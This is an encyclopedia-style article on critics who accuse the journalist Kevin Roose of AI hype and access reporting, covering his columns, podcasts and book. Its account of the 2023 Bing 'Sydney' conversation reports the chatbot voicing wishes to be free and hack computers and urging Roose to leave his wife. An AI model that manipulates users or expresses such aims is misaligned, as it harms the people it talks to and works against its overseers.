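# Criticism of Kevin Roose's AI Journalism as Hype or Access Reporting

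## Roose's AI reporting since 2023 and the people who criticise it

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and the technology industry. He was a technology columnist at The New York Times from 2017 until the summer of 2026. He now writes for The Atlantic and co-hosts *Machine Gods*, a podcast about AI, with Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer. Roose is among the best-known reporters on AI, and he has persistent critics.

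Since 2023, critics have made three charges against Kevin Roose's AI reporting. They say he overstates what AI can do and treats the companies' forecasts as evidence. They also say he is too close to the people he covers and goes easier on them than a reporter should. Finally, they say he writes as if powerful AI were certain to arrive, while neglecting the damage AI is already doing.

### His work on AI

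Roose covered a wider beat before he focused on AI. He wrote a column for New York magazine and hosted *Real Future*, a television series about technology, before he became a Times columnist (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). At the Times he created *Rabbit Hole*, an audio series about how the internet radicalises people. His website also lists an early investigation of deepfakes (realistic fake images or video of real people) and *Futureproof*, a guide to living alongside automation.

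A conversation on Valentine's Day 2023 made Roose a leading voice on AI. Microsoft had just built a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, using technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Roose spent two hours testing its limits. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide. The chatbot, whose internal code name was Sydney, produced text about wanting to be free and to hack computers, then declarations of love and advice to leave his wife. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) conceded that he had pushed the system "out of its comfort zone", and told readers that it was not sentient and could not carry out any of its threats. The Times published the whole transcript, about 10,000 words according to The Ringer (2023). Within days, Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that the conversation was perhaps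 the most prominent case of the new Bing's odd behaviour.

The column also reversed Roose's judgement of a week earlier, when he had told readers that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He now thought the chatbot unfit for contact with people. He was less worried about its factual errors than about the possibility that such systems would learn to influence their users, and might one day act dangerously themselves. He returned to that worry in much of his later writing. In July 2023 he reported from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and found that dread was common among its staff. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Roose compared himself to a food writer at a new restaurant whose kitchen staff "wanted to talk about nothing but food poisoning". By March 2025 he was urging readers to prepare for AI that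 could match people at nearly everything.

Alongside his column, Roose made *Hard Fork*, a weekly Times podcast about technology, with Newton. He valued its looseness. "We can change our minds," he told Longform, a podcast of interviews with writers, whereas print pieces "feel so permanent". His critics quote his columns, podcast episodes and social media posts, but an offhand post is weaker evidence about his journalism than a claim he chose to put in a column.

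In June 2026 Roose announced that he would leave the Times to start a company with Newton. Its first product, *Machine Gods*, is a twice-weekly show that began in October. The public broadcaster NPR distributes the show and sells its advertising, and the two hosts each own half of the company, according to *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). Roose, formerly a newspaper columnist, now half-owns a business that so far depends on public interest in AI. His book about the leading AI companies, *The AGI Chronicles*, came out within weeks before the show's launch. In NPR's announcement (NPR, 2026), he complained that most coverage of AI is "either cheerleading or doomsaying". He and Newton call their alternative "AI realism".

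Roose has kept his standing with other news organisations despite the criticism. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) introduced him as a "noted tech journalist". David Remnick chose him as the guest for a review of the year in AI on The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, broadcast on 20 November 2026.

### What the charges mean

AI hype is any claim about what AI can do, or soon will do, that goes beyond the evidence. Warnings can be hype too, if they credit the technology with abilities nobody has shown it to have. Whether a claim was hype also depends on what people knew when the reporter made it, so a wild guess can be hype even if it later comes true.

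Most of the disputed claims concern large language models, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what is likely to come next, and the models produce new text by repeating such predictions. An essay in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, explains the Sydney conversation in these terms, comparing the chatbot to an improv actor who follows the "yes, and" rule of accepting a partner's premise and adding to it. Roose supplied the premise of a hidden dark self, and the model extended it. Microsoft had also supplied a premise through hidden instructions at the start of every conversation, which gave the chatbot its name and manner.

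Roose himself had offered a similar explanation. In the column, he described language models as "guessing at which answers might be most appropriate in a given context" and suggested that his own questions might have led to the strange replies. He and his critics therefore agree on much of how these systems work but disagree about what follows from it. Roose ended the column by saying he felt that AI had crossed a threshold, and many of his critics thought nothing about how the models work justified that feeling.

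Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. In the introduction to *Q&A* (2025), her Columbia Journalism Review interview with the journalist Max Read, the journalist Camille Bromley gives the usual meaning, a system that can match or exceed people at any cognitive task. Read replied that no widely accepted definition includes a way to measure whether AGI has arrived. In a March 2025 newsletter, he cited one definition that did include a number, which The Information had found in documents about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It defined AGI as systems capable of earning OpenAI's earliest investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion in all. A forecast that "AGI is coming soon" could therefore refer to a superhuman mind, software that does office work, or a very profitable company. Readers cannot check the forecast, or show that it is hype, until its author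 says which meaning is intended.

Present harms are the damage AI is already doing, for example to workers' pay, to children who confide in chatbots, or to people whose faces appear in deepfakes. The term distinguishes this damage from the catastrophes that some researchers fear future systems could cause.

Access journalism is reporting that goes easy on powerful sources in order to keep talking to them. People often confuse this charge with credulity, since both faults can produce the same flattering article. But a reporter who has never met an AI executive may believe too much of a company's announcement, while one who dines with executives every week may test each thing they tell him and print what embarrasses them. To show that a reporter was credulous, a critic has to compare his claims with the evidence available at the time. To show access journalism, the critic needs something that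 the reporter softened or left out, and some reason to think that he did it to protect a relationship. A reporter can be right about the technology and still be guilty of access journalism, and his friendship with a source does not make the source's claims false.

Read (2023) made much the same distinction in *Why I cover A.I. the way I do*, before most of the attacks on Roose. Asked why prestigious publications ran fawning stories about AI, he answered that some reporters and editors "genuinely believe" what they publish. He also said that they may expect such stories to be popular, need to build credibility with sources, or work for managers who want to please an owner or publisher with friends in the technology industry. He thought most articles came from several of these motives at once. Read was describing newsrooms in general from his own experience, so his answer is not evidence about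 any particular column by Roose, but it does explain why an article's tone cannot show which fault produced it.

### The critics and what they believe

Roose's critics disagree with one another about AI, sometimes more sharply than they disagree with him. A new chatbot ability may weaken one critic's argument and strengthen another's.

Newton and Roose have tended to describe the sceptics in simpler terms. In December 2024 Newton sorted them into those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and useless, and put himself in the first camp. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that Newton was wrong about who the sceptics are and what they think. Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, named Gary Marcus and Emily Bender together as people who start from the idea that flaws in language models will keep them from anything like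 superintelligence. That describes Marcus fairly well, but Bender rejects the terms of the question about superintelligence.

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, denies that language models understand anything. A profile in TIME retells a thought experiment that she and a co-author used to make this point in 2020. Two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and listens until it can predict each person's replies, then cuts the line and impersonates one of them. The deception may hold in small talk, but if the other islander asks for help against a bear, the octopus can only offer patterns of words, with no grasp of what a bear is. Bender worries about the islander who trusts the reply. She stresses similarly practical harms: falsehoods that models state with confidence, bias, heavy energy use, and poor performance in languages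 other than English.

She has since extended the argument to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a grant proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues, who needed one attractive label for a mixed set of research problems. People now apply it to chess programs, protein prediction, face matching and chatbots, which she thinks have too little in common to count as one technology. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call people who predict disaster and people who promise abundance "two sides of the same coin", because both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be powerful and autonomous. If that is right, a reporter who frightens readers about superintelligence misleads them about as badly as one who promotes it.

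Marcus, a cognitive scientist, takes AGI seriously as a goal but criticises the way companies are pursuing it. At an event reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, three years after the release of ChatGPT, he called language models useful but said that they lack models of the world and cannot reliably follow even simple instructions, such as not to make things up. In his view, AGI of some other design might still deliver the revolution that the companies have promised. He made these remarks before the wave of AI results in mathematics in 2026, so they show his general position but cannot be taken as a judgement of today's systems. He is closer to Roose than to Bender in regarding the control of powerful AI as a real and unsolved problem. He shares Bender's concern about bias and misinformation, and is also concerned about copyright, education and the flood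 of machine-made text on the internet.

The journalist Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, asks who gains and who loses from automation. He draws on the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Read, explaining Merchant's approach to CJR, said that people can oppose a technology because it threatens their living, whether or not it works. A machine that does a job well may threaten the worker more than one that does it badly. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Merchant (2026) rejected the prediction in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* and said that what the big technology companies were already doing was bad enough, but he thought the fear might help the movement against them.

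Read, whose newsletter covers the internet, the technology industry and the media, is the least critical of the group about the technology itself. In March 2025 he wrote that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022, that he used it to make and clean up transcripts, and that wholesale dismissals of it annoyed him. He had some sympathy for Roose's complaint of a "social penalty" for taking progress towards AGI seriously. He wants people to see language models as impressive, flawed and ordinary, and hopes that familiarity will help bring them under "democratic control". He directs his criticism at the press. He told CJR that the Times had been "a huge driver" of the latest round of hype, and that journalists should "put some distance between ourselves and the people in the industry" instead of borrowing their terms, especially "AGI". He thinks using that term helps companies that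 need to raise money.

The angriest attacks come from Defector, a sports and culture website whose writers have no special standing in AI research. Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* starts from a post in which Roose wrote that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". The essay grants that this is true in a narrow sense, but objects that Roose uses a modest point about usefulness to place much larger claims beyond dispute: that the technology is really intelligent, that it is the future, and that people are wise to adopt it now. Another Defector article attacks his use of the word "intelligent", an objection similar to Bender's.

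The essay rejects motives such as web traffic, access to executives and the hope of a job in the industry as too cynical to explain Roose. It suggests instead that he sincerely believes in picking winners, and has picked the rich and powerful men behind AI. The writer calls this a suspicion and has no reporting to support it. This accusation differs from access journalism because it holds that Roose sides with the powerful out of conviction, rather than trading soft coverage for interviews.

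## Whether he overstates what AI can do

Critics who accuse Roose of hype say he writes columns announcing a revolution after a company shows him a striking demonstration or an insider tells him what is coming. They say nobody without a stake in the product tests the claim before he publishes.

Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* makes this charge most plainly. It criticises Roose's column on OpenAI's 2024 demonstration of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Roose thought the most telling detail was that OpenAI's employees talked to the chatbot as if it were a person, and he wrote that people were getting chatbots with "playful intelligence, basic emotional intuition". The Defector writer replied that the employees' job was to show the product at its best, so their behaviour was evidence only of what OpenAI wanted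 people to believe. The writer found only one word of caution in the column, an "if" about how quickly the chatbot responded, but in the passage Defector quotes, Roose also allowed that "some of it may be showmanship" and noted that the staff knew they were dealing with statistical predictions. He still drew a conclusion about a new era of AI helpers from a sales demonstration.

### The lunch-box app

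Early in 2025 Roose demonstrated vibecoding himself. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had popularized the term, which means building software by describing it in ordinary English and letting an AI model write the code. The New York Times published Roose's column on 27 February as *Think AI Overrated?* (2025), and The Irish Times published it a week later as *Not a Coder?* (2025).

Roose, who is not a programmer, had spent several months making what he called "software for one", small tools for his own use. For his main example, he asked the service Bolt for an app that would use a photo of his fridge to help him decide what to pack for his son's school lunch. Bolt built a simple web page, chose image-recognition software to identify the food, and wrote a procedure for suggesting meals. The app, LunchBox Buddy, was ready in about ten minutes and suggested a turkey sandwich.

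Roose found vibecoding "mind-blowing", but he also described failures. He had struggled for weeks with a tool to answer his email, and a website he made for a local tyre shop included invented customer reviews. He concluded that vibecoding was "probably best for hobby projects, not essential tasks", but added that this "might not be true for much longer".

On 2 March, Marcus answered with four objections in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*. The first concerned originality. Marcus thinks the main question about any impressive AI result is whether the system can do such things in general or has only reproduced something from its training data. On the code-sharing site GitHub, he found Deep-food, a project that turns a photo of a fridge into recipes, and he also pointed to a finished app of the same kind. He presumed that Roose's tools had learned from such code, but he did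 not show that Bolt had copied any of it. Roose, however, had not raised the question of originality.

Marcus also argued that AI developers often get a solution 80 per cent right quickly and then find the last 20 per cent extremely hard, as the makers of driverless cars have. Roose had admitted that the tools made mistakes, but Marcus complained that he treated the mistakes as temporary, and thought he had done the same with chatbots' false statements in 2023.

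Marcus's third objection was that someone who cannot write code will struggle to fix it, and will struggle even more to maintain it years later. He allowed that a bad lunch suggestion does little harm, but said a faulty email tool could do serious harm. Roose's weeks of trouble with such a tool support this point better than anything in Marcus's reply.

Marcus also complained that the Times had "evidently" not made Roose consult outside experts, who would have called his examples too easy. Marcus was inferring this, but the column is consistent with it. Roose quoted Karpathy and cited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, but he quoted no programmer who had inspected LunchBox Buddy.

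Marcus was hardest on a claim that Roose had hedged. An amateur could get a small, unreliable app in ten minutes, even though similar code existed elsewhere. The weak part of the column is its suggestion that AI might soon replace programmers and perform "similar feats in other fields", because a lunch app with well-known predecessors is very little evidence for that.

### The AGI forecast

Two weeks later, Roose made the general case for taking powerful AI seriously in a column of 14 March 2025, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. He began by saying that the people building the technology seemed the most worried about it. Nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning of chaos when he covered social media in 2010, he wrote, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were now all saying that something like AGI was near. He conceded that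 executives profit from such predictions, so he also cited independent experts, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

He next cited a set of hard competition problems in mathematics on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 9 per cent and its later model o1 had scored 74 per cent. He added that programmers had told him AI now did most of their actual coding. Finally, he argued that stronger cybersecurity, modern energy infrastructure and rules against the worst harms would be worth having even if AGI never came.

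Roose predicted that at least one AI company would soon announce that it had built AGI, most likely in 2026 or 2027 but perhaps before the end of 2025. A company could fulfil that prediction with just a press release, and a company that needs investors has a reason to issue one. Roose also expected AGI itself in about 2026, since he wrote that people should prepare now even if it came "a decade later than I expect — in 2036, rather than 2026". He thought that arguments over whether the announced system was "real" AGI "mostly won't matter", because humans would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence anyway. Readers can check whether a company makes the claim, but it is much harder to say what evidence would count against the rest of the forecast.

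The test scores are better evidence than a lunch app, since they compare two models on the same problems. Roose's use of expert opinion is weaker. He named seven people who supported his view and gave the doubters one sentence without naming any, though he did list some ways progress might stall. Citing Hinton is also awkward. In his reply to the coding column, Marcus had recalled that Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, as far as Marcus knew, AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

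*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites Roose's column when describing the companies' argument that big advances are "just around the corner". In the column, Roose attributes those words to engineers and entrepreneurs he met every week, but he plainly agreed with them.

### Attributing a mind to a chatbot

Bender objects to how people talk about these systems. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a New York magazine profile of Bender published two weeks after the Sydney column, used Roose's conversation as an example. Bender told Weil that people had made "machines that can mindlessly generate text" but "haven't learned how to stop imagining the mind behind it". She said people could respond to the chatbot's lines about hacking and manipulation in two ways. They could treat the chatbot as a dangerous agent with ill will, which she described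 as the "Terminator fantasy", or they could recognise that the technology "really encourages people" to see an agent where there is none.

The profile's unflattering description of Roose's dialogue is Weil's own, as are the questions about why a company would design a product this way. Bender, as Weil quotes her, neither names Roose nor judges his column. In the column, Roose told readers that the chatbot was not sentient, and his fear that such systems would learn to influence people does not depend on their having minds. But his questions about a "shadow self" had invited the model to write as if it had one, and the column brought that text to millions of readers.

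Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna, a sociologist, have said little about Roose by name. In a 2025 interview about their book *The AI Con* on the podcast The Vocal Fries, Hanna called him "probably the worst offender" among credulous technology journalists. She was discussing a column that she said she had skimmed. Bender said that in the Sydney conversation Roose had "entered into this long interactive fiction and lost track" of what he was doing. That goes too far, since he had allowed in his column for the effect of his own questions. When the pair noticed on their own podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that he had profiled a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about superhuman AI, Bender said, "Of course."

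In the column that Hanna had skimmed, Roose asked whether AI systems might one day deserve moral consideration. The column also prompted Defector's *Only Kevin Roose's Editors Despise Him More Than I Do*, which is mostly about the word "intelligent". Roose had written, in his own voice, that experts were taking AI consciousness more seriously "as A.I. systems grow more intelligent", and the writer objected that this presents a disputed claim as background fact. The writer distinguished great calculating power from intelligence, and a convincing imitation of sadness from actual sadness. The writer also argued that if a chatbot could earn moral consideration because people fall in love with it, then by the same reasoning a person whom nobody loves should have less.

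That last argument is against a position Roose had raised only as a question. The complaint about the word "intelligent" is fairer, since he could have named the abilities that had improved. But many researchers use the word to describe what a system can do, without implying that it has experiences, and by that usage his sentence is unremarkable. He was still using the word in October 2026, when he told CBS News that people were facing "very intelligent, charming sociopaths".

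### The Times and the chatbot boom

A few columns cannot establish a pattern across a newspaper. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) looked for recurring images and stories in company websites, statements by technology leaders, and The New York Times. Searches of the Times for "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "chatbot" returned 97, 46 and 723 items. After removing duplicates and unrelated items by hand, Bareis read the remaining 86 articles, which ran from November 2022 to August 2024.

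Bareis cites five items by Roose, all from early 2023: the Sydney column, the transcript, an article on the AI "arms race", an episode of the Times podcast *The Daily*, and an interview with Pichai. Bareis thinks the transcript did much to make people see chatbots as eerie and dangerous, and that, more generally, some of the Times's coverage "tried to entertain more than to inform".

Bareis found that the image of a battle between technology giants came more from the Times than from their chief executives, which complicates the idea that Roose simply passes on what companies tell him. Pichai told Roose in the interview that he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race".

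The study is also relevant to Roose's later argument that people should believe alarmed insiders. Bareis points out that warnings of human extinction drew enormous attention to chatbots, and that no company stopped developing AI as a result. But Bareis selected the articles by hand, gives no count by journalist and does not compare the coverage with another newspaper's. The study therefore cannot show that Roose was worse than his colleagues, and all three of his disputed 2025 columns appeared after the period it covers.

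### Useful, and what else?

On 17 June 2025, Roose posted that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". Albert Burneko replied in Defector the next day, and his logical objection is stronger than his theory about Roose's motives. Being in denial means irrationally rejecting evidence, and nobody who does that can be a serious critic of cars or opera either. Roose's claim is therefore true of any subject, and readers learn nothing about AI in particular from it.

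Burneko added that nobody really denies that AI has some uses. Marcus and Read, for example, both accept this. The post therefore matters only if it weakens the larger doubts about AI, and usefulness does not settle those, since a pocket calculator is useful too.

A single social media post cannot show that Roose was making this leap, but he came close to it in the March column, where he found it "implausible" that anyone who regularly used AI for serious work could think that progress had hit a plateau. Regular users may well notice improvement, but they are poorly placed to judge how long it will continue. Roose needed the test scores and the experts to support that judgment.

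### The predictions in late 2026

Roose's forecast of an AGI announcement runs to the end of 2027, so it cannot have failed yet. His expectation of AGI itself in about 2026 is harder to judge because it depends on the definition, and the one he used, "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do", includes no test for whether a system has met it.

Roose was right that progress would be fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts with the year's results. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 per cent before OpenAI's o3 model to 24 per cent with it, and then to 40.7 per cent. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the top score rose from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent.

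Others besides Roose expected fast progress. The median forecasts in the survey were 40 per cent for FrontierMath and 60 per cent for OSWorld, and the largest error, on the cybersecurity test Cybench, was an underestimate of 20 points. Hanna's remark in May 2025 that there were "diminishing returns on scaling" is hard to reconcile with the progress that followed.

Marcus has a mixed record. He wrote that errors in AI-written code "will likely persist for decades". Nobody can confirm that after 21 months, but the errors had not gone away a year after he wrote it. Willison (2026) recommended Clive Thompson's New York Times Magazine article "Coding After Coders" as an accurate picture of the industry, and quoted a passage that still mentions AI's "penchant to hallucinate".

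Professional programmers have adopted the tools anyway. Thompson spoke to more than 70 software developers and addressed the worry that letting error-prone AI agents release code is reckless. Marcus had asked for this kind of reporting, and Roose's own newspaper published it a year later.

Marcus's other prediction looks less likely to hold. He could not imagine non-coders getting such systems to work "well enough for prime time", except perhaps in very narrow uses. By January 2026, according to The Applied AI Observer's *Journalists Learn to Vibe Code* (2026), Casey Newton, who is not a professional programmer, had built a complete personal website in about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence* describes coding for ordinary people as something that "finally feels possible". The word "finally"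 suggests Roose was premature in February 2025. A personal website is still close to Roose's hobby projects, and the evidence against Marcus would be stronger if people who cannot read code were running software that others depend on.

A forecast can come true without having been carefully reported. If one journalist makes a prediction after asking independent engineers to try the tools on unfamiliar problems, and another makes the same prediction by repeating what executives told him, readers cannot learn from the outcome which of them tested the claim. In February 2025, LunchBox Buddy showed little about whether AI could write unfamiliar software, and later improvements in the models do not change that. Marcus was therefore right to ask for a harder test, even if non-coders do go on to build serious software. A long run of good forecasts would be stronger evidence of Roose's judgement than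 one, so his earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, which Defector also brings up, is relevant.

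## Whether he is too close to the companies

Critics who think Roose is too close to the AI companies say this kind of closeness develops gradually, without any explicit bargain. A reporter covering AI needs insiders who will talk to him, and insiders prefer reporters who treat them kindly. After enough of these conversations, the reporter starts to see the industry as the insiders do.

In December 2024, the technology critic Paris Marx argued in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that technology journalism in general is "far too close to the people and companies" it covers. Marx drew on the journalist Sam Harnett's study of early reporting on Uber and other gig companies. Harnett found that reporters had adopted industry terms such as "sharing economy" and had let the companies call themselves technology firms, which hid what business they were in. Marx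 believes this coverage helped Uber weaken taxi regulation and workers' rights.

AI coverage relied on companies well before ChatGPT. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied British news about AI in 2018 and found that nearly 60 per cent of articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study covered no American newspaper, so it is background rather than evidence about Roose.

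To show that this happened to Roose, a critic needs to find people he should have consulted but didn't, questions he failed to ask, or ties he hid from readers. It would also count against him if he had stopped publishing things the companies disliked. His March 2025 column on AGI offers some support for the charge, because in it he trusts alarmed insiders and gives the doubters a single sentence. But the column doesn't show that he held anything back.

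### The Amodei interview

Marcus made the most specific accusation. Early in 2025, Roose and Newton interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on *Hard Fork*. In the post where he attacked the lunch-box column, Marcus wrote that the hosts "essentially accept everything Amodei says without questioning" and that he could hardly imagine a friendlier interview.

Marcus does not name a statement by Amodei that the hosts should have challenged, or a question they should have asked, so his complaint is mostly about tone. A friendly interviewer can still get an executive to commit to something he later regrets, and a hostile one may get only a rehearsed denial. The charge would be much stronger if Marcus had identified one doubtful claim that the hosts let pass.

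His more precise criticism is that *Hard Fork* never told its listeners that many working programmers were deeply frustrated with AI coding tools such as Cursor, which ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. If he is right, the hosts presented the product mainly as its makers and admirers saw it. They could have fixed this without being rude to anyone by interviewing a couple of unhappy programmers.

Marcus also pointed out that Newton's boyfriend had recently started work at Anthropic, and that Newton had assured listeners there was no conflict of interest. Roose took part in the interview, but the relationship is Newton's.

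### What the hosts disclose

A year later the hosts were still telling listeners about their ties. In the Hard Fork episode *‘A.I.-Washing’ Layoffs? + Why L.L.M.s Can’t Write Well + Tokenmaxxing*, broadcast on 20 March 2026, Roose paused the discussion for what he called "our disclosures". He said he worked for the Times, which was suing OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity. Newton said his fiancé worked at Anthropic.

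If the copyright lawsuit biased Roose at all, it should have biased him against OpenAI. Newton's tie gives him a personal reason to want Anthropic to do well. Listeners who worry about the show's independence therefore have more reason to watch for favouritism towards Anthropic than for softness towards AI companies in general. Disclosing the tie helps them do that, but they still can't know what a host without it would have asked.

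Roose has since left the Times for The Atlantic, which made a deal with OpenAI instead of suing it. Read told CJR that this was probably the smart strategy for a publisher's management but not necessarily good for its writers. New York magazine's owner, Vox Media, had a similar deal, and when Read asked to keep one of his articles out of it, the company's lawyers told him he could not. Writers apparently have little say in these deals and see little of the money, so The Atlantic's deal is a weak reason to suspect Roose. Readers of his stories about OpenAI still ought to know about it.

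His partnership with Newton matters more, because Newton's tie to Anthropic is now also a fact about Roose's business partner.

The March 2026 episode also shows how the hosts treat corporate claims about AI. Atlassian and Block had announced large layoffs, Meta was reportedly about to, and all three had linked their plans to AI in some way. Roose raised the possibility of "AI washing", or blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Newton gave Atlassian's chief executive "a pass" for being fairly candid. He was much harder on Block, which had roughly tripled its staff since 2019 and had spent $68 million on a company event with Jay-Z five months before cutting about 4,000 jobs. Roose added that Block's shares had jumped 17 per cent the day after the announcement, and that companies were learning how much investors like a story about AI. He was also surprised that OpenAI, Anthropic and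 Google, which presumably had better models than anyone else, were not making mass layoffs.

Roose does question what executives say. But he risked little by doubting Atlassian, Block and Meta, because his reporting on AGI depends more on the cooperation of other companies. In the same conversation, he relied on an unnamed venture capitalist for the claim that the startups most committed to AI spend more on AI tools than on payroll. He allowed that this "may be an outlier", but did not mention that an investor in such companies has an interest in spreading the idea.

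### The quarrel over Newton's essay

Several of the attacks people associate with *Hard Fork* were responses to Newton's solo December 2024 essay, which sorted people into two camps on AI.

Newton used Marcus as his main example of a sceptic. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that Newton had emailed him, received notes, and published two hours later. Newton's essay associated him with the view that superintelligence might never arrive and that language models would fade like crypto fads. Marcus had told Newton in those emails that AGI would come, but would need new ideas. He also rejected the two camps, because a stupid system can be dangerous. People can, for example, use a model that can't tell fact from falsehood to produce propaganda. He agreed with Newton that governments should prepare for more dangerous AI and that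 AI needs regulation. Marcus also quotes a harsher criticism from the journalist Ed Zitron, who called the essay's rhetoric "disgraceful".

Marx connected these complaints about fairness to an opponent with closeness to the companies. Newton had supported his case with a list of AI's uses, drawn from news stories he keeps on file. Marx found the list overwhelmingly positive and some of the stories misdescribed. Marx also argued that Newton was repeating the position of the AI safety movement, and that belief in coming superintelligence leads governments towards rules that suit the industry. A well-connected reporter can still embarrass a company, however, and Disconnect praised Newton's investigation into working conditions for Facebook's content moderators.

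Only some of this applies to Roose. Marcus later called both hosts "chummy" with the industry, and Roose shares many of Newton's views about AI. But Roose did not write the essay or handle the correspondence with Marcus, and Zitron's remark was not about him. Critics who want to show that Roose treats sceptics unfairly have better evidence in his own March 2025 column.

### Belief without a bargain

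Roose might write as he does even without access to executives, as Read's interview with CJR suggests. Read observed that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers are "unquestionably non-skeptics", yet Roose and several others were warning that journalists underestimated AI. Read thought their online audience helped to explain this. He guessed that whenever Roose posts about AI, people reply that it is a scam or does not work, and a writer who reads such replies all day can easily think he is arguing against a sceptical majority.

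This explains the columns' embattled tone better than it explains Roose's beliefs. To explain those beliefs, Read pointed to the language that journalists borrow from the industry, above all "AGI". The term also had a precise commercial use in 2025, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI end the partnership if its board declared that AGI had been achieved. Read worried about columnists in particular because he expects a small group of bosses, politicians and investors to decide how far AI replaces workers, and journalists still have some influence over those people.

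Albert Burneko offers a much less charitable theory in Defector, that Roose backs whoever seems likely to win. Burneko imagines people who treat every opinion as a prediction. To them, a critic who calls cryptocurrency a scam is predicting that it will fail. When Donald Trump won the 2024 election and removed restrictions on crypto, such people concluded that the critics had been wrong, but Burneko thought this proved the critics right. He suspects that Roose expects the victory of the men he backs to excuse whatever he wrote before it.

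Burneko's claim that Roose backs winners is hard to disprove. If Roose praises a company, he is backing a winner, and if he criticises one, he may have picked its rival. To support the claim, Burneko would need a case in which Roose changed his position because power had shifted, with no new evidence about the technology. He cites Roose's record on crypto, which is not such a case.

Roose does have a record on crypto, although Burneko mentions it only in passing and quotes none of it. In March 2021 Roose turned one of his Times columns into a non-fungible token (NFT), a tradable certificate of ownership recorded on a blockchain, and sold it at a charity auction for more than half a million dollars. A year later the Times published his long beginner's guide to crypto. Burneko argues that a reporter who had been so interested in crypto and NFTs should have become more careful about the next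 technology Silicon Valley promoted.

According to Disconnect, Newton admitted in December 2022 that the sceptics had been right about crypto. In January 2024 he told the crypto investor Chris Dixon on *Hard Fork* that he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about crypto, because almost everything he had written was at best irrelevant and at worst about things that people had lost a lot of money on. Newton was speaking for himself, so his apology should not be attributed to Roose.

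Read told CJR he would like someone prominent who believes in AI to explain why it will transform the world when crypto did not. Part of the answer is that programmers and office workers use AI in their jobs every day, while crypto never found a comparable place in ordinary work. But readers would also want to know what Roose now does differently when a founder tells him that something will change everything.

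### The AGI Chronicles

Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, published on 6 October 2026, is the largest test of the value of his access, which its publishers used to promote it. The description on BulkBookstore's *The AGI Chronicles* page advertises "unprecedented access" to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Simon & Schuster's *Kevin Roose* page offers an account of AGI's creation from "the people who are bringing it into existence". NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) page lists more than 150 interviews with insiders at the three labs, along with unpublished company documents and research memos. These descriptions are written to sell books, but a critic of access journalism could cite them as a clear statement that the book tells the insiders' story.

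The Atlantic published an excerpt at the end of September about the quarrel that produced Anthropic. 龙 summarised it for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In 2017 OpenAI needed money because Elon Musk was withdrawing. Five people told Roose that two of its leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, came up with a "Countries Plan" to auction rights to OpenAI's future AGI to governments. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take the technology from a private company anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money. Another summary, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), lists China and Russia among the possible bidders.

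Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, objected in a December 2017 email that the plan would worsen an arms race and might lead to human rights abuses. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

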